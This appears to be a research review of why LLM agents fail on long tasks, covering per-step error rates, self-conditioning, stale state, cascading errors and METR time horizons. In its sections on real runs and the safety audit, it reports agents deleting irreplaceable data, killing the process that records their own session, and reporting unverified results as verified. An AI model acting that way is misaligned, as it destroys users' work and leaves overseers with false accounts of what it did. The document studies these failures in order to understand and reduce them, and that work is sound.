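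If steps become harder in longer tasks, the error rate per step is not constant, and a rate measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones. Zhao tested this with chains of simple sums in which each step used the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all 24 values right in 697 of 800 runs when it had to produce 24, but got the same first 24 right in only 573 when it had to produce 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger effect. Neither model was working as an agent, but an agent's context also grows as a run gets longer.

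The average error rate per step can also fall as runs get longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a language model's errors concentrate at a few decisive points in its output, so the success rate falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts. The argument is about words and parts of words, but something similar may hold for agents' steps. If a 100-step run and a 2,000-step run each contain five deletions and the other steps are harmless, the longer run may be no more dangerous.

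A forecast that assumes agents never recover from errors is too pessimistic. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error they made, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Under pⁿ, any error fails the task, so both figures would be zero. The gap between them may overstate how much recovery helps, because agents probably recover more often in easy tasks, which they are also more likely to complete.

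*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model to show how much recovery can reduce failures. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, the long-run failure rate is about 1 in 33 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, the rate drops to about 1 in 183. Recovery can prevent a destructive error only if the agent notices its false belief before it runs the command. At PocketOS, the deletion finished before the agent could correct itself.

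Better models may also be worse at correcting the errors they still make. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. The lower correction rate offset only a small part of the gain in accuracy. After correction, about 25% of GPT-3.5's answers were still wrong, compared with 5% of the stronger model's.

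Finally, an average error rate doesn't show how serious the errors are. Suppose an agent makes 990 edits that the user can undo and 10 deletions that the user can't. If its error rate is 1 in 1,000 for both edits and deletions, the expected number of wrong deletions is 0.01. If its error rate for deletions is instead 1 in 100, the expected number is 0.1, ten times as high, but its average error rate is only 9% higher. An agent that checks carefully before each deletion could make far fewer irreversible errors than its average error rate suggests.

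Errors may well be more common where the stakes are higher. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that the number of mistakes in failed runs rose from the first third to the last. If agents leave deployment and cleanup until the end, the most error-prone steps will also be among the most dangerous. The stakes also depend on what an agent could reach by mistake. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* therefore counts permissions that an agent holds but doesn't normally use. At PocketOS, these would have included the token's power to delete storage.

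## Whether stronger models track state better in controlled tests

Researchers measure how often models lose track of a changing state by giving them tasks in which the correct state is known at every step. In these tests, stronger models stay accurate for much longer, especially if they reason before answering. The results are less encouraging when the state changes without notice and the agent has to decide to check it again.

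### The running-sum test

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or search for information. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn the researchers name one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. For example, if the first two words are `chair` (−30) and `river` (45), the correct answers are −30 and 15.

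The tests covered two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, it would average at least one error about every 22 turns.

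Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps than smaller ones, and the gains didn't appear to shrink as models got larger. This supports the optimists, because the larger models were more reliable at repeating a step that most of the smaller ones could also do, and had no advantage in knowledge or planning.

The models mainly had trouble keeping a running total. They were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

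Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found a similar benefit from size in a 400-step record-keeping task. Part of the task was to recognise records that had already appeared, sometimes hundreds of steps earlier. Late in the runs, Qwen3-8B made its first such error at a rate of about 1 in 80 steps, compared with 1 in 640 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 1 in 2,200 for the 32-billion-parameter model, though the last figure is based on only two errors. However, the largest model lost a simple count of the records in two of its 20 runs, while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models never did.

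### How earlier errors lead to later ones

In the running-sum test, the models also became less accurate from one turn to the next. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn against the model's own previous answer, so the decline wasn't just an early mistake carried into later totals. If "river" was worth 45, a model that wrongly reported −31 for "chair" and then 14 for "river" would get the second turn right.

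The decline may have happened simply because the context gets longer, or because models might be more likely to make errors when they can see their own earlier ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was about equally long in every version, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the planted errors.

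Even when the history was entirely correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But even these three became steadily less accurate as more errors were planted in the history.

Increasing model size alone therefore didn't remove self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, including this one. Because a run that has already gone wrong is more likely to go wrong again, the error rate per step isn't constant, as the pⁿ formula assumes it is.

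### What reasoning changed

Self-conditioning disappeared when the researchers let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that training that rewarded correct results may have made the models less likely to continue patterns in the context. Another is that the test removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked through each turn separately. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

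Other remedies were weaker. Ordinary models still self-conditioned when prompted to write out their steps. Asking models to recheck their previous total had mixed results, partly because the checks took up context and contained errors. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only if those turns contain everything the model needs.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six. With reasoning, the results in September 2025 were as follows.

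| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column uses the horizon formula, which assumes a constant error rate. All four models are more than a year old. The test also differs from an agent's work, because the model receives the whole list at once and nothing changes while it adds.

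Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) are more pessimistic about reasoning in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They gave twelve models puzzles that involve turning one arrangement of items into another through a series of moves. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% once a puzzle needed between 19 and 31 moves. They attribute this to a limit in how current models read their own earlier text. Extra training on good solutions raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

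But finding the right moves requires planning as well as tracking, so these results don't show that tracking alone fails at such short lengths. GPT-4o, used for many of the calculations, is also far behind current models. The practical advice to let models hand the exact steps to a program has better support. On one set of puzzles, models that could do this solved 76–94%, compared with 17–42% for models that reasoned in text.

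### The MD5 test

The test by Pai and Xian is closer to an agent's work because the model has to act through tools. The model, gpt-oss-120b, computes an MD5 fingerprint by scrambling four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to call them in the right order, copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next, and swap their positions after each round. A mistake in any of the 196 calls makes the fingerprint wrong.

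The model was run through the hosting company Fireworks for the count given earlier, which was 21 correct answers in 34 finished runs and 71 runs without an answer. Through a second company, Groq, it finished only two runs, both wrong, and gave no answer in 71. Still, the 21 correct runs show that a fairly small model can carry exact values through nearly 200 dependent steps.

In every failed run, the tools had computed correctly. The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong positions after a round. In a harder version, the researchers replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which computed each operation three times and took a majority vote. Failures still came overwhelmingly from the copy that kept track of the numbers, and correcting all the arithmetic didn't fix a run in which that copy had made a mistake.

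Some of the mistakes were systematic. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, as if it had already done the rounds in between, and none of those runs succeeded. Repeating a run may not protect against this kind of error, since the model can make the same mistake at the same place.

### The model and the harness as separate causes

The harness had the largest effect in the MD5 test. Like other reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a separate channel from its replies. The model could finish the calculation if the harness sent that reasoning back to it on every turn, but otherwise it usually began to loop or stopped early, within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text in the model's ordinary messages instead didn't help.

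This seems to conflict with the running-sum test, where reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the running-sum test, the history contains every word so far, so a model can recompute the total from the beginning. In the MD5 test, the model also has to know which round it has reached and which number goes where, and it may keep track of this mainly in its reasoning.

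The same model can therefore be reliable in one harness and useless in another. Pai and Xian found that some hosting services accept the returned reasoning and others reject it, so a company could make its agent worse just by switching hosting services. Likewise, if errors fall after a model upgrade, the cause may be a new harness introduced at the same time.

A harness can also give the model the facts it needs to remember. Serval added 10 to the running count in Qwen3-8B's record, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When the harness stated the true count before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text before each message made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs, but it lost count in none when the true count followed that text. These reminders came from a program that always had the correct count,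 and a real harness would need an equally reliable source.

The model still matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing, so it tests learning as well as tracking state. *Tycho* (2026) lists scores from the benchmark's standard harness. The best model released by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.5%. By November, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, GPT-6 Astra 63% and Claude Fable 5.2 81%. Because the harness was the same, the improvement came from the models.

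Yet Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 on the benchmark's public games in *Tycho*'s harness, which has models write programs that simulate each game. The official scores come from different games, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the older model probably had far more ability than the standard harness showed.

### When the environment changes during a run

In the tests so far, only the model changes the environment. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on stale observations. An agent sees a fact on a page, the fact changes without notice, and the agent then has to act on it. The agent can always find the new value by returning to the page.

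In one task, the agent uses email, a calendar and a booking site to choose a clinic appointment, and a session's location changes after the agent has seen it. In another, an insurance policy's payment limit changes before the agent approves a payment. The researchers varied what the agent saw just before the final step.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder to check, with a link | Current value shown |
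|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

In the insurance tasks, the stronger model, Claude Opus 5, went back to the policy without a reminder and was right every time, while Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller and cheaper model, was right once. But Opus 5 failed every clinic task without help. The wording of the instructions may explain the difference. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the policy might change, and the clinic instructions had no such hint. Opus 5 may have been better than Sonnet 5 at acting on a hint, but no more inclined to check without one.

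The numbers are small, and Sonnet 5's improvement is no longer statistically significant after correcting for all the tests in the study. In the clinic task, showing Opus 5 the new location helped far more than reminding it to check, and that difference remains significant after the correction. The test is also demanding, since many people wouldn't reread a clinic's address a few minutes after seeing it. But an agent should check again before deleting something, and Opus 5 usually failed the clinic task even after a reminder and a link.

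Stronger models do better when they are warned that something is wrong. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on office and technical tasks in which other agents' reports were outdated or false. For example, an agent might report that a new version of a service was working when the monitoring page showed that it was failing. Weaker models tended to accept the reports, while stronger ones checked the evidence. However, the instructions told every agent that the reports conflicted, a warning that agents don't get in most accidents.

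Even with the warning, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully completed only 28.7% of the tasks. Much of the difficulty came after the agents had worked out what was true. In one comparison, the models passed 28% of tasks that only asked them to investigate a conflict, but 11% of those that also asked them to fix it. More reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting but 3% at its highest, because at the highest setting it kept repeating itself until it ran out of steps.

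Agents can also miss a change while investigating an environment. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), where agents have to work out how an environment behaves, they gave identical descriptions before and after a change in 36% of the relevant runs. GPT-6-Luna did so in 66%.

### When the log is wrong about the system

In the running-sum test, the log is the state, so a correct log means a correct total. A real agent's mistakes also change files and databases, and removing a mistake from the log doesn't undo those changes.

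In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's log disagrees with the plan it is editing. They stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for an event, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. These models got 50% of the next few entries right with the original log, but 44% when the researchers rewrote the log to show the correct value and left the wrong one in the plan. A note that described the mistake and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%, although part of that gain came from giving the answer.

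The researchers found a larger effect in a simulated set of everyday apps. They undid a change that an agent had made to a database, then let a model continue from the log. The model completed 28% of tasks when the log still showed the change as successful, and 45% when it showed a failure. Even with the false success message, the models made the missing change again in about half of the runs.

Removing old mistakes from the log, the obvious remedy for self-conditioning, may make new mistakes less likely, but it also hides the evidence that something still needs repair. It would be safer for the harness to keep a short, accurate note of any mistake whose effects remain.

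Agents can also end up with a misleading log without anybody editing it. In the planning task, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and in 393 of them the plan contained a wrong value that the system had accepted with a success message. The message meant only that the system had stored the value. Likewise, a success message after a deletion means only that the target is gone, whether or not it was the right target.

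### How far the results apply to real systems

The running-sum and MD5 tests supply everything the model needs, so they measure how well it uses information it already has. In the accidents described earlier, the agents mostly lacked a fact they could have looked up. The PocketOS agent could have remembered the log perfectly and still not known that the volume held live data. In the junction case, self-conditioning probably wasn't the main problem, since the ten earlier repairs had gone well and left no obvious errors for the agent to imitate.

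These tests are better evidence about facts that an agent learns and then loses track of during a long run, such as whether a folder is shared. Stronger models should track such facts better, provided the harness keeps them in the context.

Real work is also easier than these tests in one respect, because an agent on a real computer can list the folder or query the database again, so it rarely has to carry a value through hundreds of steps. An agent that misremembers a file name will often get an error message and try again, whereas a single wrong digit ruins an MD5 calculation. Failure in these tests therefore doesn't imply an equal failure rate at work.

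That advantage depends on the agent deciding to look, and the clinic results show that even a leading model may not. It also helps little if the agent looks only after an irreversible action. To avoid a wrong deletion, an agent has to predict correctly what the command will do. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested this by asking seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to predict the state of an environment after an action. With reasoning on, they were right at least 99% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 19–25% of the time when it changed something. Newer models may do much better. However, a model that usually mispredicts changes could still get a high average score on a test that mixes the two kinds of action.

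## How wrong beliefs start, spread and go unnoticed in real runs

In one run on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to move into the folder failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

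Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use this run in *Failure as a Process* to show how long a false belief can last. They studied 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs and marked three points in each: the error that decided the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median run length was 27 steps. The median position was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point of no recovery, and about step 16 for the first visible sign.

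*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers more kinds of work. It presents 2,518 runs, many of them released as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Of these runs, 1,851 are on Terminal-Bench tasks, which the paper classifies as computer use. Another 565 are on software engineering tasks, in which agents repair real programs, and 102 are analyses of biological data. The software and terminal runs average about 30 steps.

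### What the annotators counted as a mistake

TRAVERSE counts a step as a mistake only if the agent commits to a decision (merely reading a file doesn't count), the decision is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was.

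This definition includes bad plans and badly written commands, which aren't environment-state errors, and leaves out wrong beliefs that were reasonable on the available evidence. In the earlier example, a colleague moves a survey into the test folder after the agent has checked the folder. TRAVERSE doesn't count the deletion as a mistake if the agent had no reason to expect a change. Deleting something valuable that has nothing to do with the agent's task doesn't necessarily count either. The study's error rates therefore don't measure how often environment-state errors occur.

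The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and agents still solved the task in 30.5% of them. Another 588 runs, 43% of all failures, had no single mistake that the annotators could identify. Findings about first mistakes therefore do little to explain these failures.

### Where false beliefs come in

The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into types and label each as a root error or a cascade error. The table shows the four largest groups.

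| Group | Share of all mistakes | Share that were root errors | Approximate number of root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions, such as invalid commands | 45% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning | 24% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning, such as assuming something untrue about the system | 11% | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment, such as working in the wrong folder | 7% | 75% | 360 |

Most faulty actions followed from an earlier mistake, so counting only failed commands would often miss the cause. But there were so many faulty actions that they were still the largest single source of root errors. The researchers conclude that reasoning and planning start failures and that faulty actions are mostly symptoms, which is true if we compare the proportion of each type of error that were root errors.

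These groups can't show how many mistakes came from false beliefs. Deleting the wrong file, for instance, counts as a faulty action even if the agent deleted it because it was wrong about what the file was. The finer types would be more useful, but when Gemini 3.5 Flash classified the same mistakes, the two models agreed poorly on those types (0.30 on the same scale).

Zhao and colleagues give a better estimate, because people checked and finalised every label that Claude Opus 4.6 drafted. In 30.7% of the failed runs, the decisive error was a false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. For example, one agent saw a message that `sudo`, which runs commands as an administrator, was not found. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and created it somewhere else. In another 27%, the agent had the information it needed but forgot a requirement,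 misread some output, ignored contrary evidence or skipped a basic check. Lack of knowledge explained only 24%.

The accidents described earlier fit this pattern, since most of those agents could have found out the truth by checking. However, some false premises are about what the user wanted, not the state of the system. The two studies also draw heavily on the same public collection of runs, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other.

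Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, HORIZON, to find out how the causes of failure change as tasks get longer. They took tasks that agents could solve and lengthened them by adding steps or joining several tasks. Two of their seven failure categories cover false beliefs about a system. An "environment" failure occurs when the system changes or misbehaves, or when the agent doesn't notice whether it has changed. A "false assumption" is a general expectation that the agent treats as fact without checking. In one run, an agent saved a list of files to disk, saw nothing printed, and reported that there were no files.

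Environment failures made up 17.3% of failures on operating-system tasks and 11.3% on web tasks. False assumptions were rarer, at 7.5% of failures on database tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen. But they report these shares by task type and model, not by task length, so their figures don't show whether false beliefs cause a larger or smaller share of failures in longer tasks.

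The shares probably understate the role of false beliefs too. According to the project's website, the model that labelled the failures chose one primary cause for each run, so a bad plan based on a misread folder could count as a planning error. In the robot-arm tasks, 94.9% of failures were planning errors, but there the agent wrote its entire plan before the arm moved, so it had no chance to misread the result of an action. Wang and colleagues checked the labels against a person's on only 40 runs, though agreement was high.

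### A two-state model of how errors spread

In the software engineering runs behind TRAVERSE, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In a simple model of how this affects a run, each step is either right or wrong, and the chance of an error depends only on the step before.

Let w be the share of steps that are wrong in the long run. These consist of right steps followed by a fresh error and wrong steps followed by another error:

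w = 0.030 × (1 − w) + 0.404 × w

Solving for w gives 0.030 / 0.626, or about 4.8%. If errors occurred independently at this average rate, an agent would complete 30 steps without a mistake about 23% of the time (0.952³⁰). In the two-state model, an agent that starts out right only has to avoid new errors, and it does so for all 30 steps about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰).

The expected number of wrong steps per run is about 1.4 either way, but in the two-state model the wrong steps occur in fewer runs, with an average of about 2.4 in each affected run instead of 1.9.

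The study also reports how many steps and runs contained errors, which makes it possible to test the model.

| | Software engineering | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average error rate, two-state model | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average error rate, observed | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| 30 steps without error, if errors were independent | 23% | 3% |
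| 30 steps without error, two-state model | 40% | 20% |
| Runs without error, observed | 54% | 55% |

The model gets the average error rate nearly right but predicts too few error-free runs, especially on terminal tasks. Errors are therefore concentrated in even fewer runs than the model predicts. More than half of the terminal runs had no wrong steps, and the rest averaged 7.5.

Differences between tasks probably explain much of this. If some tasks are easy and others are very hard, most wrong steps will occur in the hard ones, where the next step is also likely to be wrong. The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% would then partly reflect task difficulty, so it wouldn't measure how much one wrong step affects the next. Runs also vary in length, and short ones are more likely to have no errors.

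Still, some errors cause others. This can happen through self-conditioning, or because the first error leaves something wrong in the system, as when every later page of the website went into the wrong folder. According to Gemini's labels, the share of mistakes that were root errors, meaning they didn't follow from earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. These labels are somewhat uncertain, because a model that reads a series of errors may link unrelated ones.

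Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, used a different method and also found that errors cluster. At each step, they compared the task state implied by the agent's log with the true state recorded by the benchmark. In a simulated customer-service job, errors came in bursts more often than independent errors would. On a set of research questions, most actions were still valid when agents drew intermediate conclusions, even though their picture of the task was mostly wrong by then. Someone checking only whether each action made sense would have noticed few problems. In simulated household tasks, however, agents often recovered from their wrong beliefs.

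### What clustering changes in the dispute

Because errors cluster, two improvements with similar effects on the average error rate can have very different effects on accidents. Clustering alone doesn't support either the optimists or the critics.

Suppose a new model recovers better from errors, so that the chance of a second error right after a first falls from 40.4% to 20%. In the two-state model, the average error rate drops from 4.8% to 3.6%, but the chance of completing 30 steps without an error stays at 40%, because the agent is still as likely to make an error after a correct step. If the new model instead halves that likelihood, the average error rate falls to 2.5% and the chance of an error-free run rises to 64%.

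At PocketOS, the agent's wrong guess about the volume led directly to the deletion. Correcting the error afterwards would have been too late, so only a lower rate of new errors would have helped. Another agent created a stray folder named `~` by mistake, then deleted a home folder while removing the stray one. A better response to the first error would have been enough to prevent that deletion.

Clustering also affects how well checks work. When several errors are caused by the same false belief, a check that misses one is likely to miss the others, so asking an agent to confirm its plan five times may be little better than asking once. But a check that exposes the belief can prevent a series of errors.

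### Feedback from the environment

Agents repairing software missed their own mistakes in 76% of the runs that went wrong, yet still solved the task in 72%. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* attributes the difference to feedback. When an agent breaks a program, a test fails and often points to the faulty line. The test passes once the agent repairs the program. An agent that sets up a server or a shared folder may get no such signal.

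This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't separate the effect of feedback from other differences between the tasks. Mistakes may be harder to recover from in terminal tasks. Within each group, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. In software engineering, agents recovered equally often whether or not they had noticed, and on terminal tasks the rates were 18% and 16%.

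Overall, agents never acknowledged their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that had one. Most agents that did acknowledge it were reacting to an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. These figures come from models reading the agents' written reasoning, so the figures exclude anything an agent noticed but didn't write down.

Even the high recovery rate in software engineering is little reassurance about deletions, because a run counts as recovered if the agent finished the task, whether or not it restored lost data. Tests also detect a fault only after the agent has changed the code. That is soon enough when the agent can reverse the change, but too late when it has deleted a database.

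### When the evidence is there and nobody acts on it

Agents often fail to correct a wrong belief even when the log contains evidence against it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them (72%), evidence against the error appeared in the log before the run failed. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of those 68 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to check some results noted that the distances to several gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

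The paper also describes a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. The chat pages showed what had gone wrong, but the agent kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Every run in the sample failed, so these figures overstate how often agents ignore evidence. An agent that sees a contradiction and corrects itself is more likely to succeed, and successful runs aren't in the sample. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by including 610 successful runs. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successes, but did so before it was too late in only 37% of the failures. So agents do use such evidence, and those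 that use it are much more likely to succeed.

The 95 runs have other weaknesses. Claude labelled them all, and the researchers have no measure of how well its labels match a person's. The runs come from collections published in 2025, and in nearly all of them the agents answered questions. In 92 of the 95, no agent changed a shared or outside system. In one part of the main collection, 26 of 58 runs ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

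The measured recovery rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs, while the TRAVERSE annotators found a mistake in 23% of solved terminal tasks. The two teams used many of the same runs, so the gap probably comes mostly from their definitions. Zhao and colleagues count a mistyped command that the agent corrects at once as an error, but TRAVERSE usually doesn't, so a recovery rate based on the broader definition would be much higher.

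Other models do not yet reliably catch what the agent misses. TRAVERSE gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, complete records of failed runs and asked them to find the first mistake. The best scores were 26.8% on software engineering tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read runs as they unfolded, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable. Its detection of false premises rose from 15% to 32% when it was told what the task required, because many wrong assumptions look sensible to a reader who doesn't know the goal.

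Training helps models find mistakes. TRAVERSE trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to do this, and it did better than the six larger models. When Scout chose among several finished attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. But this method requires each attempt to run in its own copy of the environment, because on a live system a wrong deletion in any attempt would take effect before Scout made its choice.

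### Unsafe actions in the safety audit

TRAVERSE also searched all 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, including those in which the agent solved the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 65 actions, about one for every 39 runs. They included 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged the risk in only 3%.

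In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment's results. In another, the agent killed the process recording its own session. Both runs passed their final tests. The number of solved runs with an irreversible destructive action was 3 according to one model and 14 according to another, out of roughly 1,150 (0.3% and 1.2%). That is a wide range for the figure that matters most to someone who sees only that the task succeeded.

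Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents deleted files or freed memory to keep working. This supports the critics' argument, because a short run is less likely to fill a disk. However, the researchers don't report how often agents took unsafe actions per step early and late in a run, so the audit can't show how quickly the risk grows.

Annotators had marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct. Under the benchmark's definition of a mistake, clearing a folder to free space can count as correct because it moves the task forward. An agent could therefore lower its error rate on this benchmark and still be just as likely to destroy something.

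The audit doesn't record what the agents believed. The agent that cleared the largest folder may have made an environment-state error by thinking the contents were disposable, or it may have overreached by deleting files it recognized as experimental results. Better tracking of the system's state would prevent only the first kind of deletion.

### Whether stronger agents did better

Neither the TRAVERSE study nor *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares weaker agents with stronger ones, and HORIZON offers only a poor comparison. TRAVERSE's software and terminal runs came from five models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but the study doesn't report recovery or error rates for each model. It compares newer models only as judges of other agents' runs.

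Wang and colleagues compared two models from different companies. GPT-5-mini solved 33.4% of its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 39.9%. Environment failures made up 32.5% of Claude's failures, while GPT-5-mini failed mainly through planning and memory. This could suggest that a model with a better memory fails more often for other reasons, but two models are too few to show a trend. The paper is also inconsistent about which models were tested, since a figure caption gives the same success rates for the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

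Zhao and colleagues tested seven models in three harnesses and found that higher pass rates didn't consistently come with fewer failures from false premises and other misused information. Claude Sonnet 4 in the Terminus 2 harness passed 40% of its runs, but 80% of its failures were of this kind, which is about 48% of all its runs. Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands passed only 31% of its runs, but about 30% of its runs failed this way. The models were all of roughly the same generation, so the comparison provides little evidence about larger gains in capability.

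Later results suggest that such gains do help. Across all the runs that Zhao and colleagues analysed, about 38% failed because the agent misused information. Claude Opus 4.6 failed only 18% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the benchmark. Even if misused information caused all of those failures, the rate would be less than half what Zhao and colleagues found, assuming the tasks are about equally hard. But this calculation counts only errors that made the agent fail, so it misses runs in which the agent solved the task but destroyed something along the way.

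## What task-horizon and repeated-run benchmarks show

METR has the longest series of comparisons between weaker and stronger agents, with estimates for models going back to 2019. Its results rule out the possibility that agents lose track of their environment very often and usually fail the task as a result. They give much less information about how often agents destroy data.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

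In January 2026 METR adopted a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and measures each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

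METR fits a curve to these results. For a task that takes a human t hours, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as:

Success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Success is 80% at a length of h / 4^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

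The horizon measures how long tasks take humans. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because the agents take fewer actions.

### The trend and the newest values

The table shows some of METR's estimates on the January suite. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

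| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

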